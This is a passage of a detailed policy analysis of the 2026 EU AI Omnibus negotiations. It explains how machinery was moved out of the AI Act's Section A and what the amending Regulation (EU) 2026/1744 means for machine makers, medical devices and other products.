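Eurostat counted 450.4 million people in the EU on 1 January 2025, so a blocking minority had to represent more than 157.6 million of them. The ten governments represented 131.9 million, or 29.3 per cent, about 26 million too few. The other 17 governments represented 70.7 per cent of the population. If all 17 had supported the transfer, it would have met both the population requirement and the requirement for 15 member states in favour.

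But Germany would have needed almost all of the remaining governments. It could have lost at most two small countries. It could not have lost France, Italy or Poland, because any one of them would have taken the opponents above 35 per cent of the EU's population. Poland, the smallest of the three, would have brought them to 37.4 per cent.

Agence Europe also named Hungary as an opponent, though Politico's list did not include it. Adding Hungary would have raised the opponents' share to 31.4 per cent and their number to 11. Any two more governments, whatever their size, could then have blocked the transfer by abstaining.

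Reports from the same week suggest that other governments sympathised with the ten. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries take position on AI Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation*, wrote on 23 April that governments largely opposed putting the AI rules into sector laws. Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported the same day that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI. Both reports are consistent with Politico's count, since ten governments may have objected outright while others had reservations.

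Germany's possible allies were harder to identify. France, Italy and Poland had joined Germany in February to ask for clarity on machinery law (Digital Watch), but so had Spain. Finland's written comments came closest to Germany's position. Finland supported moving medical devices to Section B and thought that a wider transfer, or a more flexible Section A, could reduce paperwork without lowering essential safety requirements. It also warned that a transfer would move away from common rules and needed discussion first.

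The procedure also favoured the opponents. The Cypriot presidency was negotiating from the Council's March position, which left products in Section A, so Germany had to build a majority to change it. Germany also needed the Commission to agree, because the Commission had not proposed to move machinery, and at this stage of the procedure the Council can change a Commission proposal against the Commission's will only by unanimity.

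Governments that opposed the transfer but wanted the postponement still had a reason to offer Parliament a concession, because without a deal the duties for Annex III uses would start in August. The presidency was already consulting them on four options. Bertuzzi reported that they were more flexible about which AI systems should count as high-risk.

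## From failed talks to a deal, 17 April to July 2026

By 17 April 2026 the Cypriot presidency and Parliament's negotiators had provisionally agreed on most of the AI Omnibus. Five issues remained for the talks on 28 April, including the ban on nudifier systems and Parliament's plan to move every law in Section A to Section B. The talks failed, mainly over that plan. The negotiators met again on 6 May, and by the next morning they had agreed to move only machinery.

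### The presidency's four options

The presidency set out its offer in a note to the governments, the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). It argued that a full transfer would largely exempt sectors such as medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. As an alternative, it proposed five changes that kept all twelve laws in Section A:

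- The Commission could limit individual duties under Articles 9 to 15 where a sector law gave equal or better protection, as long as the overall level of protection did not fall.
- The Commission would have to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to combine procedures under the AI Act and sector law.
- A component would fulfil a safety function only if its intended purpose was to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A component whose failure endangered them would still count as a safety component.
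- Providers would not have to look for risks that their system's purpose clearly did not pose. The presidency mentioned safety components in machinery, many of which hardly affect fundamental rights.
- Manufacturers would keep their choice of conformity assessment under sector law. They would not need a notified body just because a product contained high-risk AI.

The first change resembled the priority clause Germany had proposed in February but was stricter. The sector law had to protect people as well as the Act did, not just share an objective with it, and no manufacturer could skip a duty until the Commission had confirmed that the protection was equal. The fourth change was close to another German request from February, on fundamental rights.

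The presidency expected that Parliament might want more. It therefore asked the governments which of four options they could accept.

| Option | What it added to the five changes | Laws leaving Section A |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | None |
| B | A mandate for CEN and CENELEC to write "bridge standards" between the AI Act and sector law | None |
| C | A rule on which risks count in classification, aimed at machinery and radio equipment | None |
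| D | The rule in option C | Some, "for example the Machinery Regulation" |

Option B took up an idea from the paper by Denmark, Slovenia and Spain. Option C concerned radio equipment law, which protects the orderly use of radio frequencies as well as people's safety. If a wireless router uses AI to choose the least crowded channel, for instance, a fault might disturb other devices without endangering anyone. The option would have clarified that such a system is not a safety component.

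Table.Media described the options as moving step by step towards Parliament's position. The largest step was from C to D, because only D would have taken any product law out of Section A.

On 16 April, the day before the presidency's note, Table.Media reported that Parliament's negotiators thought the Council's latest proposal did not go far enough and had set out their arguments in an unofficial paper.

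### What the governments answered on 22 April

The governments' ambassadors to the EU discussed the note on 22 April. They refused to soften the rules on industrial AI and, according to Table.Media, knowingly headed for open conflict with Parliament. MLex reported flexibility on what should count as high-risk, so the presidency had some room to negotiate on definitions, as in options A and C, but could not offer option D.

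Germany's written position was milder than Chancellor Merz's speech in Hannover. In December 2025, the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's federal states, had called for a review of EU rules on AI. The government replied on 21 April, two days after Merz's speech, asking for clearer rules and an end to double regulation in heavily regulated industries, "without reducing the level of protection" of the Act (Bundesregierung, 2026). It also wanted manufacturers to use the conformity assessments they already knew from sector law, so that notified bodies would not become a bottleneck.

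The presidency's package partly met these requests. The government's reply did not ask for any law to move to Section B, and state secretary Markus Richter's call to move "industrial regulation" came only on 30 April. One of the reply's more specific requests, unrelated to products, was for the Commission to confirm that simple statistical models, such as linear regression, were not AI systems under the Act.

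### The Social Democrats' letter

Merz's coalition was divided over the changes. Before the negotiations, lawmakers from the SPD, his junior coalition partner, wrote to German members of the European Parliament urging them to oppose changes that would weaken the Act's framework. They argued that exemptions for individual sectors could create inconsistencies and reduce protection, particularly for consumers. This account of the letter comes from CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*, which summarises a report by the news outlet Euractiv.

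Their argument about consumers was strongest for toys and medical devices, which Parliament also wanted to move. It was weaker for factory equipment, although machinery law covers consumer goods too, such as robotic lawnmowers.

The letter was unlikely to change minds in the CDU and CSU, whose members sat in the group that had demanded the transfer. But it gave other members a reason to doubt that the exemption was a common German position. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown* reported the split on 4 May, after the talks had failed, and described Merz's effort as a "last-ditch push". Four days earlier Richter had asked for a partial transfer, which would have left some consumer products under the Act. He may have been responding to the SPD's objections, but the failed talks had also shown that the full transfer could not win agreement.

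### Why the talks of 28 April failed

The negotiators began at 1 p.m. Brussels time on Tuesday 28 April and gave up in the early hours of Wednesday. *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (Foo, 2026), a Reuters report, put the length of the talks at 12 hours. People with direct knowledge of the talks told Reuters that some countries and some lawmakers had insisted on exempting industries already subject to sector-specific law. The Council side would not agree to the exemption.

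In a trilogue the presidency speaks for all the governments, so Germany was formally on the side resisting its own request. Its main allies were in Parliament, where the centre-right EPP was pressing for the transfer. IAPP reported that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who worked on the file, called the breakdown a "German EPP coup" in league with the far right.

Parliament's two lead negotiators were also divided over the mandate they both had to defend. Arba Kokalari of the EPP said the Council needed to show it was serious about cutting overlapping rules. According to Casovan in *AI Act Omnibus*, Michael McNamara of Renew saw the logic of reducing overlap but warned that sector law could turn out to be "deregulatory rather than simplifying". Casovan adds that the Commission did not support the exemption either, which left Parliament's negotiators with no ally in the other two institutions.

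Table.Media described the ban on nudifier systems as a second point of contention, but by mid-April the two sides had agreed on the principle and were arguing over details. For example, the presidency's draft still left open whether a provider's safeguards against nudified images had to be "effective" or merely "adequate". Negotiators can usually settle such a question in a night, but whether product laws should leave Section A was harder to compromise on.

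### How the August deadline worked on both sides

Without a new law, banks that used AI to assess borrowers and companies that sold software to screen job applicants would have to comply with the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, before the standards were finished.

Machine builders were less exposed because their duties were not due until August 2027. An EPP negotiator could therefore hold out for machinery, and governments could refuse to move any product law, while companies in other sectors bore most of the immediate risk. The next morning, van Sparrentak and Kokalari each blamed the other side for the delay.

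DIGITALEUROPE had proposed in March that lawmakers pass the postponement separately. That would have spared the banks and recruiters, but would also have removed the pressure that later helped produce a concession on machinery. In April the association's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, told IAPP that the delay gave lawmakers another chance to avoid up to €31 billion in unnecessary compliance costs. She gave no breakdown or time span for that figure, which was many times the yearly savings the Commission expected from its whole proposal.

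Others thought the risk was too high. Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the original Act as an adviser to Benifei, warned that the dispute could sink the AI Omnibus and undermine the work on standards. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired that work at CEN and CENELEC, hoped the structure of the high-risk rules would not change. In a post that Casovan quotes, he wrote that such changes would "invalidate some of the foundations" of several years' work. The continuing argument over Section A therefore added to the uncertainty about which standards companies would need.

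Reuters' sources expected the talks to resume in about two weeks, while heise online's *Blockade in Brussels*, citing Politico, said the negotiators had postponed them indefinitely. Ireland would take over the Council presidency from Cyprus in July, so a new team would have to complete the negotiations if they lasted until then.

### What had changed by 6 May

By the time the negotiators met again on Wednesday 6 May, Germany had narrowed its request, as Richter's remarks in Cyprus on 30 April showed. This helped its case, because a government that objected to exempting toys or medical devices could accept a partial transfer more easily than a complete one.

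Germany also reportedly had France's support by then. If so, the ten governments opposing the transfer had lost one of the three large countries that could have given them a blocking minority.

Lobbying continued on both sides outside the talks. industriAll Europe wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, that the proposals would hollow out the EU's common approach to safe AI. In the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Moratorium für den AI Act in greifbarer Nähe* (2026), published on the day of the talks, Bavaria's digital minister, Fabian Mehring, told the negotiators that they had to agree that day to postpone the high-risk deadlines.

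On 6 May, before the result was known, Politico published *Germany set to secure win for industry in AI talks* (Haeck, 2026). The headline suggests that the outline of a concession was already visible in Brussels, but the details still took most of the night. Table.Media reported that the two sides debated industrial AI into the early morning and that the negotiating team appeared at 4:39 a.m. on 7 May. The negotiations lasted nine hours, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026).

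### The bargain of 7 May

The deal moved machinery to Section B and left the other eleven laws in Section A. Bracy reported in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that the negotiators also set two of the remaining deadlines at dates between their starting positions.

| Issue | Council before the talks | Parliament before the talks | Deal of 7 May |
|---|---|---|---|
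| Laws leaving Section A | None | All twelve | Machinery |
| Providers of generative AI already on sale must mark its output by | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Each country must have a regulatory sandbox for AI by | 2 December 2027 | An earlier date | 2 August 2027 |

Parliament gave up nearly all of the transfer it had voted for in March. The Council had refused to let any product law leave Section A but accepted the move for machinery, while the governments that had opposed the transfer kept the common framework for everything else. From the start, both sides had wanted the new dates for the high-risk duties and the registration of Annex III systems judged not to be high-risk, so these were not real concessions. The ban on nudifier systems, which was to apply from 2 December 2026, was not a real concession either.

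The presidency's note of 17 April already contained much of the final deal. Its Option D combined the package with a transfer of some laws and named machinery as the example. The deal also kept several parts of the package, including the narrower description of a safety function and the guidelines due by 1 August 2027. The compromise text that the Council of the EU prepared for the ambassadors in May repeated the presidency's explanation of why sector law could sometimes replace duties in the Act. When the talks failed on 28 April, the negotiators therefore had a written option close to the final deal but lacked the governments' permission to use it.

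Parliament did gain more control over one part of the package. The presidency had wanted the Commission to limit overlapping duties through implementing acts, which national experts supervise and Parliament cannot veto. The adopted law instead uses delegated acts, which Parliament can veto. Bracy's report on the morning of the deal still mentioned implementing acts.

The negotiators left several of the hardest questions in the dispute to the Commission, with deadlines. It had to decide what AI rules machinery law should contain, where other sector laws made the Act's duties unnecessary, and how companies should combine the two sets of procedures.

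The first news reports differed on what had happened to machinery. Reuters wrote that the negotiators had agreed to exclude it from the AI Act, while Table.Media wrote that AI under the Machinery Regulation would no longer automatically count as high-risk. Bracy more accurately described an exemption from the Act's direct application, with AI-specific health and safety rules to follow under machinery law.

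### A German win, or one law out of twelve

Newman (2026) argued in *Deal over EU's AI omnibus package represents political victory for business* that the result showed how companies had used the EU's concern about competitiveness to shed rules they considered excessive. Unions and consumer groups also thought business had won, and regretted it. industriAll Europe said the change for machinery was "not a technical adjustment", because the strictest AI duties would no longer apply to it automatically. Agustín Reyna, head of the consumer organisation BEUC, spoke of "dangerous loopholes". The civil rights network EDRi asked Parliament and the Council to reject the agreement in *AI Omnibus deal*.

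Industry reacted more coolly than this suggests. In *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026), Bitkom, the German association of digital companies, welcomed a good signal for industrial AI but wanted the same solution for medical devices and radio equipment. The technology lobby CCIA called the postponement the "bare minimum". Kai Zenner, who advises the German EPP member Axel Voss, told Bracy that the changes were positive but "minor steps" that would not solve the structural problems of EU digital law.

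The German result was larger than it looks from a count of laws. Parliament's twelve laws included those on cableways, recreational craft and toys, which had featured little in the German debate. That debate had centred on machinery, and VDMA had said that moving machinery was the least it would accept. Germany also got more than it had asked for in February, when it proposed a priority clause that would have left machinery in Section A.

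But Germany fell short of the demands made in late April. Richter had spoken of industrial regulation in general, but the laws on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres stayed in Section A. Most of the large associations had asked for the full transfer, but the deal transferred only one law.

It is also doubtful that the win was purely German. Reuters wrote that the exclusion of machinery followed calls from Siemens and from ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. The Dutch government was among the ten that opposed the transfer, so it had disagreed with the country's most valuable manufacturer. That disagreement may have made it easier for the government to accept a concession limited to machinery.

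Machinery was also the easiest law for the opponents to give up, because it already had safety rules for self-learning systems. "A German win" is a fair description if Merz was referring to machinery in his Hannover pledge, but if he meant all AI in industrial products, he obtained only the most important part.

### Adoption

The governments' ambassadors confirmed the compromise on 13 May, according to CADE's *EU member states back compromise text revising parts of AI Act implementation*. Parliament adopted it on 16 June. Because Parliament's text matched the deal, the ambassadors could send it to ministers for approval without debate, according to the Council of the EU's *Antagande av lagstiftningsakten* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June. The EU published the law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later.

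That was six days before the old deadline. At the same pace, a deal struck after 13 May would have come too late to stop the duties for Annex III uses from taking effect. The EU could probably have moved faster, since 25 days passed between the Council's vote and publication. Even so, the two-week break that Reuters' sources had predicted in April would have left almost no margin.

The Commission's proposal amended the AI Act and the regulation on civil aviation, and the final law's title adds the Machinery Regulation.

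Governments can have a statement entered in the minutes when they adopt a law, which lets them record an objection without voting against it. The Council of the EU's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2026) contains only two statements, one from Belgium and one from the Commission. Neither Germany nor any of the ten governments that had opposed the transfer submitted one. Their silence is consistent with a compromise acceptable to both camps, but it does not prove that the opponents had changed their minds.

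Belgium supported the law and called the ban on nudifier systems a precondition for its agreement. It regretted the extra time for marking AI-generated content, which it thought left people exposed to deepfakes. It also wanted a clearer definition of when companies may process sensitive personal data to detect bias, and more encouragement to use alternatives such as synthetic data. It did not mention machinery.

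The Commission welcomed the agreement but was "deeply concerned" about two of its new deadlines. The first requires it to adopt, by 2 August 2027, the delegated acts that limit overlapping duties in the sectors still under Section A. The Commission feared that a fixed date would turn a continuing task into a one-off and might leave it unable to deal with overlaps that emerged later, as the EU added AI rules to more sector laws. The second requires guidelines by 1 August 2027 on duties that do not start until August 2028. The Commission thought that finishing the guidelines a year ahead could make them less reliable. Its statement did not object to the transfer of machinery, which it had not supported in April.

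## What the amended law says about machinery

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deletes the old machinery directive from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I and adds the Machinery Regulation to Section B, as point 21. It also amends the Machinery Regulation so that the Commission must add AI requirements to it by August 2028, and changes the definition of a safety component for every product under the AI Act.

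### The parts of the AI Act that still apply

Article 2(2) lists what remains of the AI Act for a high-risk AI system in a Section B product:

- Article 6(1) determines whether the system is high-risk.
- Article 60a, which is new, allows tests in real-world conditions.
- Articles 102 to 109 amend other sector laws, so they have no effect on machines.
- Article 110 lets consumer organisations bring collective actions over breaches of the Act.
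- Article 111 sets the rules for systems already on sale when the Act's duties begin.
- Article 112 provides for reviews of the Act. Any resulting change for a Section B sector must take account of how that sector already assesses and supervises its products.

Articles 57 to 59, on regulatory sandboxes, will also apply once machinery law contains the high-risk requirements. The 2024 list did not include Articles 60a, 110 and 111. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together.

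Under Article 60a, a member state may let companies test such systems outside a sandbox, for example in a working factory. The state must first adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission, and the company must agree a test plan with the authority. Makers of lifts and other Section A products can test under the Act's own rules in Article 60, but a machine builder has to wait for its government to adopt a framework.

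The rest of the Act does not apply to such a system. Its maker has no direct duties under Articles 9 to 15 or 17, the factory that uses it has none under Article 26, and authorities cannot impose the fines in Article 99. Penalties come instead from national rules under the Machinery Regulation. Read literally, Article 2(2) also exempts the system from the bans in Article 5, though a system meant to prevent accidents is unlikely to involve a banned practice.

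Article 2(2) covers only AI that is high-risk because of the product, so other AI in the same machine stays under the rest of the Act. For example, the provider of a chatbot on a machine's control panel must still make sure users know they are dealing with AI. The exemption therefore applies to whichever AI in the machine could most easily injure someone, which makes sense only if machinery law regulates that AI just as well.

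### The new definition of a safety component

A machine builder still needs the AI Act to find out whether its AI is high-risk, because the new machinery requirements will cover exactly the systems that Article 6(1) classifies as high-risk. But as IBF Solutions, which runs an information service on CE marking, writes, a connection to machinery law alone no longer makes AI in machines subject to the Act's own high-risk requirements.

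Under the new Article 3(14), a component has a safety function "where its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property. According to the preamble, the provider determines that purpose, and building an AI system into a regulated product does not in itself give the system a safety function.

A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI that companies use solely for non-safety aspects of:

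- user assistance;
- performance optimisation;
- service efficiency;
- automation;
- convenience;
- quality control.

Article 6(1b) limits all six exclusions. A system covered by one of them is still a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. Article 3(14) also keeps the second half of the 2024 definition, which depends on the consequences of a failure.

An AI system that sets the speed of a packaging line falls under the exclusion for optimisation if the worst a fault could do is crush boxes. If a fault could start the line while someone is clearing a jam, the system is a safety component, as it would have been under the 2024 text. The exclusions mostly confirm what a careful reader could already have concluded, so they give companies more certainty without narrowing the law's scope much.

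Damage to property may be an exception. Article 3(14) covers components whose failure endangers people or property, but Article 6(1b) refers only to "health and safety". AI that optimises an industrial oven might ruin the oven's lining but be unable to hurt anyone. Its maker could argue that Article 6(1a) excludes the system and that Article 6(1b) does not reverse that exclusion. An authority could reply that protecting the oven is itself a safety aspect, so the exclusion never applied.

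The law also leaves unclear who decides what the system is for. The preamble refers to what the provider intends, but Article 6(1a) refers to how the system is "used". If a factory relies on a maintenance program instead of brake inspections, the program's provider could lose the exclusion because of a decision it knew nothing about.

Machinery law keeps its own definition of "safety component", which is narrower than the AI Act's. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a safety component must have a safety function and its failure must also endanger people, while the AI Act requires only one of the two. The Commission's new requirements will use the AI Act's definition inside the Machinery Regulation, so that law will contain both definitions. Industry had complained about the two definitions, and moving machinery to Section B did not merge them.

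### What the Commission must add to machinery law

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains the safety requirements for machines. (It is unrelated to Annex III of the AI Act, the list of sensitive uses.) Under a new paragraph in Article 8, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that add requirements for high-risk AI to this annex. The additions must reflect the "relevant requirements" in these parts of the AI Act:

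| Part of the AI Act | Subject | Closest existing rule in machinery law |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter III, Section 2 | Technical requirements, from risk management and training data to cybersecurity | Rules on self-learning machines and control systems, but none on training data |
| Article 17 | Quality management | Procedures to keep series production in line with the law |
| Article 19 | Keeping the system's automatic logs | One year of data on safety-related decisions |
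| Article 72 | Monitoring after sale | Sample tests and a register of complaints, where appropriate or necessary |
| Article 73 | Reporting serious incidents | Duty to inform authorities if a machine breaches the law and presents a risk |

The last row matters most after an accident. The AI Act counts a death, or serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, as a serious incident if an AI system led to it. Under machinery law as it stands, the maker must inform the authorities only if it has reason to believe that the machine breaks the rules, so it doesn't have to report an injury if the machine appears to meet them.

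This mandate is stricter than the one for aviation, under which the Commission must only take the technical requirements into account and has no deadline. For machinery, the Commission's rules must reflect those requirements, provide protection "consistent with" the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain had warned that duties on quality management, incident reporting and surveillance after sale would lapse under Section B, and the final text names all three duties.

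The list still omits some duties, including those in Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires companies that use high-risk AI to put competent people in charge of overseeing it and to inform workers before using it at the workplace. The Commission does not have to reproduce that article. Member states can fill part of the gap, because Article 5 of the Machinery Regulation lets them protect people who install or use machines, as long as their rules do not require changes to the machine that conflict with the regulation.

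The list also omits Article 25(4), which requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. A forklift manufacturer that buys its vision software from another firm would have to negotiate for that information and access without the Act requiring the supplier to agree. Jungheinrich had already complained about getting too little information from a provider.

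The word "relevant" and the limit to health and safety requirements both leave the Commission some discretion. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to look for bias that could endanger people or lead to discrimination. A camera that recognises some workers less reliably because of their build or skin colour is a safety problem, so a safety annex could easily include a rule against it. Bias that is unfair to workers but doesn't endanger them would be much harder to cover there.

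The Commission also has the problem of fitting a company's duties on quality management and incident reporting into an annex meant for the machine itself. The Machinery Regulation defines its essential requirements as rules on the design and construction of products, but some of these duties begin only after the machine has left the factory.

The Commission can update the AI rules for machines through delegated acts, without a new law. Its power to do so lasts five years from 27 July 2026 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, Parliament and the Council have two months to object, compared with three under the AI Act, and either can extend the period by two months. They can reject the act but cannot amend it.

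### Which standards makers can use in the meantime

A delegated act will state what a machine's AI must achieve, but makers will also want standards that explain how to achieve it. Standards bodies have not yet written any for AI under the Machinery Regulation. Under a new Article 20(10), a high-risk system that follows harmonised standards or common specifications under the AI Act is presumed to meet the machinery requirements for high-risk AI until equivalents exist under machinery law.

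This presumption covers only the requirements on AI. A robot's maker still has to show by other means that the arm is stable and the wiring is safe. The presumption also depends on an AI Act standard that the EU has officially cited, and those standards were late. Until the Commission adds its requirements to Annex III, the presumption has little to apply to.

The arrangement helps suppliers because a firm that sells person-detection software for both forklifts and lifts can follow the same AI standard for both, although forklifts now fall under Section B and lifts under Section A. This delays the split into separate sector rules that opponents of the transfer had feared.

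If the first machinery standard on AI covers only cybersecurity, Article 20(10) does not specify whether that standard would end the presumption for every AI Act standard or only for those on cybersecurity. The article also does not settle whether makers can use AI Act standards to avoid an outside check on the machines in Part B of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I, as harmonised standards normally allow.

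Manufacturers with no suitable standard to follow must still assess the risks. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), two lawyers who analysed the provisional text in May, advise them to limit their liability by basing the assessment on current technical standards and considering the state of science and technology. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French occupational risk organisation, also stresses that the essential safety requirements apply in full while AI standards are missing.

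### Whether the two laws overlap

The amending law's recitals contain conflicting statements about the problem the law was meant to solve. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, which help courts interpret a law but create no duties.

Recital 37 states that the AI Act complements the laws in Annex I "without duplicating them", because it addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and attacks by outsiders. Recital 42 states that applying the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation together "might lead to overlaps", which is partly why lawmakers moved machinery to Section B.

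Recital 37 covers all of Annex I, which still includes machinery, so it applies to machinery too. The two recitals are easier to reconcile if recital 37 describes the purpose of each law and recital 42 describes their effect on a manufacturer. Two laws can deal with different risks and still both require a risk assessment and records.

The provisions partly support both statements. The two laws overlap on records and protection against attack, for example, but not on training data. Recital 5 fits this partial overlap better, because lawmakers accept there that a Section A law may sometimes protect people as well as the AI Act does.

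The Machinery Regulation already had a rule for overlaps. Under its Article 9, it does not apply to a risk that a more specific EU product law covers. The AI Act is more specific than the Machinery Regulation about AI but less specific about machines, so it was doubtful whether Article 9 could settle which law took precedence.

Recital 42 barely explains why lawmakers removed machinery from Section A but kept lifts and pressure equipment there. They cite "the specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector" without describing it, and they do not mention the existing machinery rules for self-learning safety systems.

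### A forklift with AI emergency braking

EUROGIP gives anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people as examples of AI that both laws could have covered. Ståhl and Romani's forklift, whose AI brake failed to recognise a colleague, had such a system. Suppose a forklift has a camera and a model trained to recognise people, and brakes when someone steps into its path. If the model continues to learn in each warehouse, machinery law requires an outside check on it.

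Until the Machinery Regulation takes over in January 2027, the 2006 directive still applies, and it has no specific rules on self-learning systems.

| | Original AI Act, from August 2027 | Current law, from 20 January 2027 | After 2 August 2028, if the Commission's rules are in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws the maker must follow for the AI | AI Act and Machinery Regulation | Machinery Regulation | Machinery Regulation with added AI requirements |
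| Outside check | One assessment covering both laws | Machinery requirements only | Machinery requirements, including those on AI |
| Training data | Relevant and sufficiently representative | No specific standard | Relevant parts of the AI Act's standard |
| Records | AI Act logs for at least six months; data on safety decisions for one year | Data on safety decisions for one year | The same data, plus rules that reflect the AI Act's on logs |
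| Accidents | Report serious incidents | Report if the truck breaches the law and presents a risk | Rules that reflect the duty to report serious incidents |
| Warehouse operator | Duties as a user of high-risk AI | None under the AI Act | None that the Commission has to add |

The original AI Act already combined the checks under the AI Act and machinery law in one conformity assessment. EUROGIP therefore overstates the change when it says the main benefit for manufacturers is no longer needing a separate assessment under the AI Act. Manufacturers benefit more from having fewer requirements to meet until August 2028 and from finding them in one law after that.

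Workers have the least protection in the middle column. The maker's general risk assessment would still have to cover people the camera might miss, but no rule would require the maker to check whether the training images were representative. Even if machinery had stayed in Section A, the postponement would have delayed that requirement until August 2028, so the transfer makes a difference only from that date.

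The case is less clear if the maker trains the model once and then freezes it. Intertek (2025), a testing company, interprets "self-evolving behaviour" as covering what a system learned during training as well as what it learns in use. The same article, as published by Cristal Standards (2025), includes reinforcement learning systems even if their makers freeze them after training. On that interpretation, the brake with the frozen model would also need a compulsory outside check.

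The wording of the Machinery Regulation supports a narrower interpretation than Intertek's. In a passage that IBF Solutions quotes, the regulation describes hazards that arise after sale from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, and a frozen model does not evolve. Intertek, which sells testing, also has a commercial interest in a broad interpretation.

Under the Commission's draft interpretation, even the frozen brake would be high-risk if it counts as a device for detecting people. If the brake fell outside every category in the Machinery Regulation's Annex I, it would not be high-risk, and the new AI requirements would not apply to it. The definition of "self-evolving" could therefore affect more forklifts than the new definition of a safety component.

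The move could also make the rules stricter for models already on sale. Article 111 of the AI Act exempts unchanged models that were on sale before the duties start. But the forklift's new duties will come from the Machinery Regulation, and the amending law adds no such exemption there. Unless the Commission includes one, every forklift sold after August 2028 may have to comply, even if the model dates from 2027. Medical devices, which stay in Section A, keep the exemption.

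### When a machine maker still faces Annex III duties

The transfer does not affect systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that manages workers. Suppose the forklift's maker also sells fleet software that gives the most urgent jobs to the fastest drivers and scores every driver at the end of the shift. The maker would be the provider of a high-risk system, and the AI Act's duties would apply to it directly from 2 December 2027, eight months before the new machinery requirements are due.

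Other machine builders could have Annex III duties too:

- A pump manufacturer may supply AI as a safety component for running a public water supply, which is a listed use.
- A crane builder may add a camera that infers the operator's emotions. The Act bans this at work except for medical or safety reasons, and it classes the permitted systems as high-risk.

A face scan that only confirms who is starting the machine is not high-risk, because Annex III excludes identity checks of this kind.

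A single system with two purposes is harder to classify. The forklift's camera might brake for pedestrians and also score the driver's behaviour. Under Article 2(2), only the listed articles apply to a system that is high-risk as part of a machine, so the maker could argue that the duties for worker-monitoring systems do not apply either. The amended Article 43(3) specifies which assessment providers must follow when both routes apply to a Section A product, but the law has no matching rule for Section B.

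The maker's argument is weak. Recital 42 justifies the move by overlaps with machinery law, but machinery law has no rules on evaluating workers. Still, the literal wording gives the argument some support. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a cautious maker would treat the scoring function as a separate system and apply the AI Act to it.

### How far machinery is exempt

*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the amendments, says the protection for machinery was moved rather than dropped. EUROGIP also sees the aim as reorganising duties, but adds that the result depends on what the Commission writes. This caution is justified, because no AI requirements had moved into machinery law when the amending law took effect.

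The amended law exempts AI with a safety role in machines from almost all of the AI Act, including the maker's duties, the user's duties and the fines. In substance the exemption is much narrower, because the Commission must carry over the relevant technical requirements and four further articles. The rules most likely to be lost permanently are the duties of companies that use the machines, the requirement for written agreements with suppliers, and the protection against discrimination that causes no physical danger.

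The exemption is narrower than Merz's call to free industrial AI suggested. Software that a factory uses to manage workers is as regulated as before, and most of its purely commercial software was never high-risk. But the exemption could last longer than lawmakers planned. If the Commission missed its deadline, machinery would not return to Section A, and safety AI in machines would remain under the 2023 rules alone.

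## Why medical devices and other products stayed under the Act

Eleven of the twelve sector laws that Parliament wanted to move are still in Section A. They include the laws on medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment. High-risk AI in these products must meet the AI Act's requirements from 2 August 2028.

Medical devices stayed under the Act when machinery left it, although Parliament had voted in March to move them out. The Commission had proposed the same move in a separate bill that is still pending. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reported to the association's members that industrial AI had won an exemption after sustained German pressure and medical devices had not, which was "not the outcome" the association had sought.

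The separate bill probably made the refusal easier, because governments could keep medical devices in Section A in May and leave the question open for the reform of device law. After Germany narrowed its request to "industrial regulation", no large country clearly backed moving medical devices out of Section A. Device law also had no equivalent of the machinery rules on self-learning systems, so moving devices would have left a larger gap than moving machinery.

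### What changed for products that stayed

Radio equipment stayed in Section A, but a new Article 6(1c) removes much of the effect. Under the text adopted by the European Parliament and Council, a product does not meet the outside-assessment condition for high-risk classification if it needs that assessment "solely due to risks other than risks to health and safety", such as interference with radio signals. Radio equipment law always lets makers assess safety themselves and requires an outside body only for other reasons. Together, the two laws appear to take most AI in wireless products out of the high-risk class, unless another sector law also covers the product.

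Under the amended Article 43(3), having high-risk AI as a safety component does not by itself require makers of toys and some other products to choose an outside assessment. But the paragraph keeps the 2024 condition on following AI standards, and the preamble suggests that this condition still applies, since it describes manufacturers relying on standards to comply with both laws. The change would therefore help manufacturers only once those standards exist.

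Lawmakers also told the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and their sector law together. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain had asked for such "bridge standards". According to the preamble, the standards bodies should base them on standards already published under each law, so manufacturers will probably get the bridge standards last.

### When the Commission may limit a duty

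For the sectors still in Section A, lawmakers dealt with double regulation through a new Article 2(13). It allows the Commission to limit a duty under the AI Act if all of these conditions are met:

1. The AI system is high-risk because of a product under a Section A law. A system that is high-risk only because of its use, such as software for screening job applicants, does not qualify.
2. The duty is in Articles 9 to 15 or 17 to 25. These contain the technical requirements, quality management, record-keeping and the duties of importers, distributors and suppliers.
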